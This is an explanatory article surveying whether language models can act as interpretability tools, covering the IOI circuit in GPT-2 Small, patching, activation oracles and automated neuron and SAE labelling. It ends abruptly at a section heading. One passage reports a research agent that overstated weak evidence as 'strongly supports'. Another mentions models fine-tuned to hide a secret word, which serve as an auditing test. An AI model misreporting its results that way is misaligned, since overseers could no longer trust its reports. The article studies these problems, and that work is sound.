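# Can language models serve as general-purpose interpretability tools for neural networks?

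## What interpretability researchers do by hand, and which parts a language model could take over

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, a large part of the field, looks inside the network for the numbers that carry a piece of information and the parts that compute it. Researchers have done most of this work with procedures they built by hand for one network and one question. Since about 2023 they have also given some of it to language models, which write descriptions of neurons, answer questions about a network's internal state and run experiments as agents. A language model used this way is called an explainer, and the network it explains, often another language model, is the target model. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) made an early case for explainers in *Rethinking Interpretability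 in the Era of Large Language Models*. They argued that hand methods are hard to scale to very large networks, and that prose can express patterns that a heat map of important words cannot. They ranked hallucinated explanations, which are fluent but have no basis, first among the dangers.

Whether explainers can replace the hand-built procedures in general depends a good deal on what those procedures involve.

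### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. An activation is what the network computes internally for a given input, usually the vector at one layer and one token position. For example, when GPT-2 Small processes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the 768 numbers at the second "John" after layer 6 are an activation. Replacing that "John" with "Tom" changes those numbers.

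The vector at each position is a running sum called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the final "to", the residual stream initially encodes the word "to" and its place in the sentence. By the last layer, it contains enough information for the model to predict "Mary" as the next word. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

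Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP blocks, write to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head weights ("attends to") the earlier positions and adds a transformed mixture of their contents to the current one. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero) attends from the final "to" back to "Mary" and copies the name forward. MLP blocks work on one position at a time, and their hidden units are the neurons. Each neuron computes a number and adds that multiple of its own fixed vector to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

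Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents several concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore began training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to reconstruct activations from a few active directions at a time, hoping each direction would represent one concept. These directions are called SAE features. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a similar direction, found in the language model BERT with a forerunner of the method. It is labeled "professional sports teams" and has a large weight in a classifier that uses such directions to identify sports news.

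The case for SAE features over plain neurons has weakened lately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its evidence for superposition and that most neurons are legible as they stand. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputed this view with tests on 23 open models. It found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Here, "unit" means any of the candidates, including neurons, heads, SAE features and other directions in activation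 space.

### One analysis from start to finish

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about the store with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections responsible for one behaviour.

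They first made the behaviour measurable. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A later audit of the same model, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports 79.7% accuracy, so the figure depends on the prompts and on what counts as a correct answer. They also made a comparison set with the same grammar but three unrelated names, with sentences like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", where no single name is the answer.

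Then they worked backwards from the output. One head at a time, they took the head's output on a three-name sentence and inserted it into a run on the matching IOI sentence. They held every other head at its original value so that the change could not reach the logits through another head. Wang and colleagues call this path patching. Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 cut the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

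After locating the heads, the team had to work out what they do. The three helpful heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, the team took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by the matrices that determine what each head writes, and converted the result into logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team therefore called the three Name Mover Heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logits of the names they attend to, so the team called them Negative Name Mover Heads.

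To find out why the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John, the team ran path patching again, this time measuring each head's effect on the Name Movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Four heads stood out (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Patching all four shifted the Name Movers' attention towards the first "John", so the team called them S-Inhibition Heads, with S for subject. Because these heads attend mostly to the second "John", some earlier component must already have marked it as a repeat. Another round of patching found two Duplicate Token Heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and two Induction Heads, which attend to the word just after the first "John". The Induction Heads rely on a pair of Previous Token Heads. From start to finish, the circuit detects the repeated name, turns attention away from it and copies the other name.

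To see whether they had missed anything, the researchers disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers added eight of these to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads, bringing the total to 26 heads out of 144.

When Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside the circuit, the remaining 26 kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They call this faithfulness, and it doesn't establish that the description of each head is true. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the two. The two behaved alike under random removals, but a search for the worst removals found sets where the gap reached 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect, so the account is incomplete somewhere. A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads had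 come even closer to the full model on the faithfulness test (a gap of 0.1 against 0.46), which suggests that the test does little to rule out incomplete circuits.

The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more mistakes. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk, the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, it was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

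### What the standard tools can establish

The simplest tool for studying a neuron or an SAE feature is a list of top-activating examples. A researcher runs the target model over a large body of text, collects the passages where the unit is most active and looks for what they have in common. The list is evidence of what activates the unit strongly in that text. It can miss rarer uses. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "Tornado". The list also doesn't establish how the unit affects the output. An automatic description of when Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron activates, for example, does not mention John.

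A linear probe tests whether an activation contains a particular piece of information. On the IOI task, a researcher could collect activations at the last name in thousands of sentences, label each one by whether the name had already occurred, and fit a linear classifier to predict the label. High accuracy on new sentences would show that a linear classifier can recover the information, but not that the model uses it. The researcher also has to decide what to look for beforehand, since a probe for repetition will not reveal anything about gender or grammar.

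The logit lens needs no training and no question. It applies the model's own final step to an activation from an intermediate layer. If h is the residual stream at some layer, the lens computes

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h)),

where LN is the final normalisation, W_U is the unembedding matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Applied at the final "to" layer by layer, it shows roughly where "Mary" overtakes "John". The catch is that it treats every layer as though it were the last. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) includes a passage on which the logit lens yields nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a version with a learned correction for each layer does. And the readout is always a list of tokens. A fact such as "the repeated name is the fourth word" may have no token to appear as.

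Probes and lenses only read a model's activations. To support a causal claim, researchers have to change the input, an activation or a unit and see how the output changes. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which switches a unit off by setting its output to zero or to an average. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a unit's usual level, so they used averages over the three-name sentences. This removes information about which name appears but keeps the information that a name is there. If ablating a unit hurts performance, the model was relying on it for those inputs. Unchanged performance is much weaker evidence that the unit was unimportant, because other units can take over, as the Backup Name Movers did.

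Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input instead of an average. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved value, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is, the experiment isolates the effect of changing the landmark.

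Putting an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, while putting a normal activation into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If a component C works only when A and B are both intact, corrupting A alone breaks C, but restoring A alone doesn't fix it. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone fixes C, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it. A patching result also covers only the difference between the chosen prompts. In the IOI sentence, researchers can change the second "John" to "Mary" to trace which name is the indirect object and where it appears, or change it to a third name to trace how the model detects a repeated name. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are not evidence about behaviour on other prompts.

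### Three jobs for an explainer

A language model could take over labelling units, interpreting single activations, and planning and running the investigation.

Labelling means writing a short description of what a unit responds to or does. Much of the work is reading, and GPT-2 Small has 144 heads but nearly 37,000 neurons, so labelling was an early candidate for automation. Researchers also have to judge how much inconsistency a label may cover. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had named a previous-token head. Over 150 ordinary text samples, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Wang and colleagues faced a similar choice with their eight backup heads. Only four of them closely resemble the Name Movers, and one of the others mostly copies the subject,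 which is the wrong answer.

Reading a single activation means finding out what one vector contains on one input. The IOI analysis shows how much work a modest question of this kind can take. The researchers wanted to know what the S-Inhibition Heads pass on about John: his name, or his position in the sentence. They built six sets of sentences in which the name signal and the position signal were intact, scrambled or reversed in different combinations, patched in the heads' outputs from each set and fitted the results. The logit difference came out at about

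2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok,

where S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and S_tok is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. Even so, Wang and colleagues could not say exactly how the heads encode either signal. An explainer that took in the vector and answered "the subject is the second name" would save nearly all of that labour. People would still have to choose the layer, the position and the question, and someone would need a way of checking the answer, which in the hand-made version comes from the patching itself.

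The third job is running the whole investigation, which means choosing the behaviour, writing the prompts and their altered versions, and deciding which experiment comes next and when to stop. Haklay and colleagues note that circuit analysis has typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time. In the usual automated set-up, people still decide which experiments to run and a language model only interprets the results. Agents also design the experiments, and they have already repeated the IOI analysis. In practice, the jobs overlap. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent pick out neurons for safety work partly by reading automatic descriptions of them, so errors in the descriptions could affect which neurons are studied.

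Some of the work people do in an investigation is plain labour. Wang and colleagues skipped several checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time, and an agent with the right tools could presumably run them. Researchers also make choices that shape the result before any experiment begins. Wang and colleagues chose to study attention heads and not the MLP blocks. They also chose to average over sentences with three different names, because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats. Atkinson and Feucht think the hard parts of interpretability are mostly conceptual questions like these, since nobody yet knows which units to interpret or what form an interpretation should take.

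## What would count as success

The claim that language models can serve as general-purpose interpretability tools is too vague to test. It could mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The most modest claim is that an explainer can automate one fixed step, writing labels for a network's units. Researchers still choose the units, collect the passages that activate them and decide how to score the result. The claim would be false if the labels were clearly worse than those a person writes from the same passages.

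In a stronger version, one explainer can answer many different questions about one model. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses "general-purpose" in roughly this sense. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. The team trained each oracle on one target model, with about a million examples of fairly simple tasks. They then tested it, without retraining, on fine-tuned copies of the target (copies with some further training). The test questions were about things that never came up in the oracle's training, such as a secret word that a copy had learned to conceal.

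A fine-tuned copy is still nearly the same network, so it would be a larger achievement for a method to work on new models of the same kind, such as Alibaba's Qwen language models after Google's Gemma. It matters whether a trained explainer transfers or only the procedure for training one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles from these two families. Each was trained for its own target model using the same procedure, so the results are evidence about the procedure.

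The most ambitious form of success would be a method that works on other architectures and other kinds of data, such as images or protein sequences, without anyone having to rebuild it. Torrielli and colleagues had to modify the training code to make an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, which has some nonstandard attention layers. One such change isn't enough to show that the method lacks this generality, but a method that needs new changes for every architecture isn't general in this sense.

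### Six criteria

Researchers ultimately want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that whatever it attributes to a unit or an activation should be true of the role that part plays in the target model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish this from behavioural faithfulness, the match in outputs that Wang and colleagues measured. Their definition of explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's intermediate activations.

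Nobody has the true explanation of a network to compare a language model's explanation with, so researchers need criteria they can measure. These should include cost, because a faithful explainer could still be too expensive to be worth using.

| Criterion | What to measure | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the answer is known | Share of correct answers about facts that researchers planted or can otherwise verify | A lower score than a hand-built method on the same task |
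| Information beyond guessing | Score with the activation minus score without it | No difference |
| Prediction of interventions | Improvement in forecasts of what a change to the input, an activation or a unit will do | Forecasts that are just as good without the explanation |
| Coverage and calibrated uncertainty | Share of units or questions that get a checkable answer, and how well confidence tracks correctness | Vague answers to most questions, or confidence unrelated to correctness |
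| Transfer | Score on a new model, architecture or data type, and the changes needed to get it | A fall to the guessing level, or a redesign each time |
| Cost | Compute and human hours per correct finding, including training and checking | A hand-built pipeline that gets the same findings for less |

Researchers should also decide beforehand how large a difference counts. For circuits, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that computation routed through the circuit must preserve the model's behaviour within a small tolerance set in advance.

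Few facts about the inside of a network are certain, so tests of accuracy usually rely on facts that researchers have planted. In the secret-word game, researchers fine-tune twenty copies of a model, each to give hints about one word without ever writing it, then ask the oracle for the word. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues got the right word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, which was hand-built. An auditor could hardly rely on a single answer at that accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the format of the question. Torrielli and colleagues got 22% from the same oracle when it answered freely and 59% when they had it score each of the twenty words.

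In this game, guessing can't be right more than one time in twenty, because without the activations the oracle's input is identical for all twenty words. In other tests, the input text alone can be enough to answer the question. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) reports results on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. An activation reader built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64%, and so did the plain model when given the input text and no activations. The reader's score is therefore no evidence that it had learned anything about the target model beyond the model's input.

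*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) evaluates predictions about interventions by counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model does on altered inputs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min, in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were renamed a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, which suggests that the original names had misled the model. The team turned thousands of such experiments into claims that an edit would change a behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. An agent estimates the probability that each claim is true, with and without an interpretability tool, and the difference in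 its score is the tool's contribution. Activation oracles and two other tools for reading activations did not measurably improve the agent's score.

Calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that are correct and conf_b is their average confidence. An explainer could get a low ECE by always reporting its average accuracy, which would be no help in picking out the good answers. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one (0.5 means that confidence is uninformative). When they asked the Gemma-2-9B oracle to write down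 its confidence, it wrote "100" almost every time. It was right in 21.7% of cases, so its ECE was 1 − 0.217 = 0.783, and its AUROC was 0.5. The probabilities it assigned to the twenty candidate words did much better, with an AUROC of 0.92. Coverage has to be reported alongside these figures, because an explainer can look reliable by answering only the easy questions.

Transfer between models can fail completely. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model to read Llama activations, it scored 0% on the currency questions, while a Llama explainer scored 79%.

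Karvonen, Chua and colleagues needed 10 GPU-hours to train an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on newer chips for one with 70 billion. After that, a new question takes one prompt, whereas earlier methods for finding secrets used pipelines of up to four steps that people had tuned for each task. Karvonen and Chua's team still wrote two prompts for each setting and kept the better one, and Torrielli and colleagues had to choose which layer to read. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6% when they read at half the model's depth and 41% at three-quarters. If an explainer's job is to predict the results of experiments, researchers can also run those experiments cheaply instead. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 edited prompts, at $1 to $2.

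### Agreement with experts

Agreement with experts' published conclusions is an unreliable test of an explainer, because the experts may be wrong or may have told only part of the story. One example is the "previous-token" head that attends mostly elsewhere. Haklay and colleagues found another in a task about which box holds which object, where several heads did not consistently do what the original researchers had said they did. Scoring by agreement penalises an explainer that describes such a head correctly. It also rewards memorising the literature, and Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads of the IOI circuit without running any experiment.

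An agent can also reach the same conclusion as the original study despite doing bad work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a research agent that repeated the indirect object identification (IOI) analysis and measured a circuit performance of −4.2%, but still reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the conclusion.

Asking experts whether an explanation looks plausible is an even weaker test, because a method can produce plausible explanations when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. In the paper's own demonstration, which used 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted sentiment better than chance. The obvious control is to run the same procedure on a randomised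 network and check whether the trained network gives a better result.

### Suggestions and evidence

The standard an explainer has to meet depends on how people use its output. If one suggestion in five is right and each takes an hour to check, each correct finding takes about five hours, which is excellent if the alternative is a week of manual searching. Torrielli and colleagues argue that for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, a good ranking matters more than calibrated probabilities, since the auditor checks the top answers by hand anyway. But if someone uses the answer itself to decide whether to release a model, the error rate has to be known and low, and missed problems count as much as false alarms. An explainer that makes useful suggestions may still miss problems, so a release decision can't rely on it finding nothing.

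In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues make a similar distinction for SAEs, which they consider especially powerful for discovering unknown concepts, even if less effective for acting on known ones. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) treats every extracted feature as a candidate until an intervention shifts behaviour in the predicted direction. He trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small doing the IOI task and found fifteen features that responded strongly to particular names. Ablating a feature lowered the model's preference for the matching name by about 0.7 logits, but with all fifteen ablated at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. These features could help a researcher decide where to investigate, but it would be a serious mistake to take them for the mechanism.

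### Are the labels about anything real?

A more basic objection is that the labels may not describe anything real. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) accuse interpretability of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a real thing. They base their argument on Stephen Jay Gould's critique of IQ research. Early psychometricians used factor analysis to reduce many correlated test scores to one underlying factor, then took that factor for a real entity, general intelligence. But factor analysis will extract a factor from any table of numbers, including one that combines oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers.

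Weatherby and colleagues regard the SAE as a modern, computationally intensive form of factor analysis. Its features summarise correlations between text and a network's internal numbers, and they think it is unclear whether these summaries deserve to be called concepts. In their view, having a language model label the features reifies them a second time. They cite the phrase "Homer takes us on an epic journey", which came with the label "numeric values and related words". They call the standard success story cherry-picked. In that story, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, held it fixed, and got the model to say that it was the bridge.

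The objection to SAEs applies less to neurons, which are parts of the original network rather than products of a second one. If Cammarata is right that most neurons can be understood as they are, researchers could skip the extra decomposition. They would still need to label the neurons, so the objection to labelling remains.

The best reply is that a label can be tested by its predictions. If "numeric values and related words" is correct, the feature should be active on prices and dates and inactive on a sentence about Homer. It was active on the Homer sentence, so the label is wrong or at least incomplete. Weatherby and colleagues' own example is a failed prediction, and other labels could make correct ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of a mechanistic explanation, and their follow-up, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), explains falsifiability as yielding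 testable predictions.

An explanation must do more than predict when a feature is active, since a mere correlate could pass that test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the model misrepresent the property by patching the information in where it doesn't belong. Testing the last two conditions requires interventions. The analogy with IQ fails here because psychometricians could not set a person's general intelligence to a chosen value and observe what changed, whereas researchers can do this with a feature. The Golden Gate experiment is an example, even if it was cherry-picked. The test must be an experiment on the target model. If a second language model only judges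 whether the label sounds right, the circularity that Weatherby and colleagues object to remains.

This reply does not justify untested labels, and even a successful test leaves some doubt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts prediction and manipulation as the measure of an explanation, but points out that large networks often contain several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour. Incompatible explanations can then fit the same experiments equally well, and telling them apart requires further interventions for which they predict different results.

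## Writing a label for a neuron or feature

Labelling is the most modest of the four claims and the one researchers have tested the longest. In the usual procedure, which dates from 2023, a researcher chooses a unit and collects the passages that activate it most strongly. An explainer model receives these passages with the activation values marked and writes a short description of what they have in common. The researcher can then have the explainer revise the description, or have it write several and keep the best.

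### From activating passages to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through the model and, for each neuron, took the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on it, and wrote a short description.

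A label can fit five excerpts by accident. To refine a label, the team had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples, measured how the neuron responded to them, and had GPT-4 revise the label based on the results. This raised the scores, which measure how well a language model can predict the neuron's activations from the label alone.

Most of the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in 2023 were poor. OpenAI reported that only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8 out of 1, and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did.

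Part of the trouble was how the team presented the evidence. Putting a number after every token made the text hard to read and the prompts long, at 2,338 tokens on average. Lee and colleagues tried plain excerpts followed by a list of the most active tokens, which reduced the average to 959. When GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. In a blind comparison on more interpretable neurons, five of the researchers rated the new labels 4.3 out of 5 and the old ones 3.5. When GPT-4 wrote the labels, the ratings were nearly equal (4.40 against 4.37), so the format seems to matter mainly for weaker models.

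### Choosing among many candidates

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, went further by generating many labels for each neuron. They worked at the research lab Transluce and labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neurons in this model have a gate. If z is the vector entering the MLP block, a neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z),

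where w₁ and w₂ are learned vectors and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The first factor is the gate, and the second can have either sign, so a neuron can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. One neuron is positive on mentions of the east coast or the eastern Sierra and negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. Choi and colleagues therefore collected separate passages for each sign and wrote separate labels.

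The explainer saw 10 to 20 passages at a time, with the most active tokens in brackets. A single attempt could easily have missed the best label for one neuron in the model's last layer. The passages that activated it most included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a bug report, and sentences in Russian and Italian. Of five candidate labels, one described technical or official documentation (score 0.01) and another mentioned stability and reliability (0.08). The best label, which scored 0.86, listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

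To get good labels from fewer attempts, the team generated 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons with GPT-4o-mini, kept the best, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write labels like those. They then took the best of 25 attempts by the fine-tuned explainer for each activation sign of every neuron. Without fine-tuning, the explainer would have needed about 150 attempts to match what it achieved with 50. Having it reason step by step before answering lowered the scores, perhaps because the candidates became less varied.

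On 100 random neurons, these labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who worked from the same passages. The explainer had two advantages. It had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert, who could also see the scores and revise, averaged three. The team had also fine-tuned the scoring model on automatic labels, so it may have learned to favour the style of those labels. With an ordinary Llama model as the scorer, the gap was smaller, at 0.38 against 0.34. Still, the expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron, so labelling one sign of every neuron in the model would take about 27,500 hours. The automatic labels cost about $21,000. An explainer can therefore match a person at this fixed step with a small fraction of the labour.

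The same procedure works for SAE features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version because an SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to read. A single label may not suit a neuron that responds to several things. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that sorts the passages that activate a neuron into groups by meaning, then refines a label for each group by checking it against the neuron's activations. Its labels predicted activations better than labels written in one pass.

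### Labels for what a unit does

All these methods describe when a unit is active, which can leave out what the unit does to the model's output. One example is the "John" neuron, L28 n2760 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi and colleagues' method produced the automatic label for this neuron that Shone and Dunlap found inadequate. The neuron is active on passages about a password cracker and passages about the fourth Gospel. These have little in common as inputs, but they share the next word, "John", which a description of the inputs can easily miss.

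In L28 n2760, the gate is open only when the activation is negative, so in practice the neuron adds its fixed vector w with the sign reversed. A label based only on the tokens that w promotes would therefore describe tokens that the neuron suppresses.

OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness in its original method. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit either function. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 labels causally, treating each one as a claim that the neuron carries the concept it names. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts.

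The alternative is to give the explainer evidence about the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) does this in two ways. The first, VocabProj, applies the logit lens to the unit's own vector instead of to an activation, and the explainer writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Computing the scores takes a single matrix multiplication and no input text. The second, TokenChange, intervenes on the unit. The researchers run 32 short random excerpts through the model, first normally and then with the unit held at a high value, and give the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most.

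To compare the resulting labels, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well each one described the inputs that activate a unit and the unit's effect on the model's output. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. For the output test, the target model continued prompts such as "I think" with the unit's activation held high, then did the same with each of two random units. A judge model then had to pick the text that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

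Labels written from activating passages did better on the input test, and labels written from output tokens did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Choi and colleagues' labels followed the same pattern and did best of all on the input test, since they had been selected for predicting activations. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence generally worked better than giving it either kind alone. For example, one feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, and it takes both facts to suggest "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 SAE features, the two kinds of label were similar for 41 and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, the output label was more general or described a different aspect of the same feature.

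Output evidence can also help with "dead" features, which never activate on the text researchers have searched. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output tokens to write new prompts for 1,850 dead features, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. In most successful cases, a start-of-text marker and a single token were enough. So some of these features were not useless, but an explainer that relied on a fixed body of text would have had no activating examples to base a label on.

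Output labels can describe only what tokens can express, which is a problem for a feature that tracks position in a sentence. They are also less informative in early layers, where much of the computation is still to come. For units in MLP layers, the judge picked the right text only 45% to 50% of the time, even with the better labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that individual MLP layers make gradual changes that are hard to steer with.

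Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer carries through the rest of the model on average. This should help in the middle of a network, where the logit lens ignores the later layers. But the average can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions corrupt the average. They got better readouts by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that produced poor readouts.

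An agent can collect both kinds of evidence itself, but doing so may not improve its results on the usual scores. *Automating interpretability with agents 2* reports that 38% of 50 labels for SAE features in Gemma-2 failed a manual check. Some were too broad or too narrow, and some described an input pattern when the feature was about predicting the output. An agent that could steer the model and revise its hypotheses only matched the standard tool's scores. Those scores measure how well a label predicts where a feature is active, so correcting a mistake about the feature's effect doesn't raise them.

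### Which units to label

The procedure will produce a label for any unit, even one that isn't a meaningful part of the network. Someone has to choose the units first, and researchers disagree about whether to use neurons, SAE features or pieces of the network's weights.

The John neuron looks like a poor unit when judged by its inputs but a good one when judged by its output. For years researchers judged neurons mostly by their inputs, and the evidence against neurons as units looked strong. Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons in large language models seemed to match clean concepts only rarely. The usual explanation was superposition, which geometry makes possible. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are almost perpendicular. If only a few concepts are relevant to any one input, a network can give every concept its own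 direction with a little interference.

Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a small one-layer model. Raters found the SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 points, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An early comparison, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, tested whether learned features had an unfair advantage because they have a built-in threshold that removes weak, noisy activations. The neurons in the comparison had no such threshold. The features still did better than neurons and random directions after the threshold was removed.

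*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes older evidence from a 2013 study of image models by Szegedy and colleagues, in which single neurons were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. If that were true in general, researchers would have no reason to prefer neurons to any other directions.

But a high score is not enough to show that an SAE feature reveals something the trained network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on versions with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the usual quality measures and automatic labels did not distinguish between the two sets of SAEs.

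#### The case for neurons

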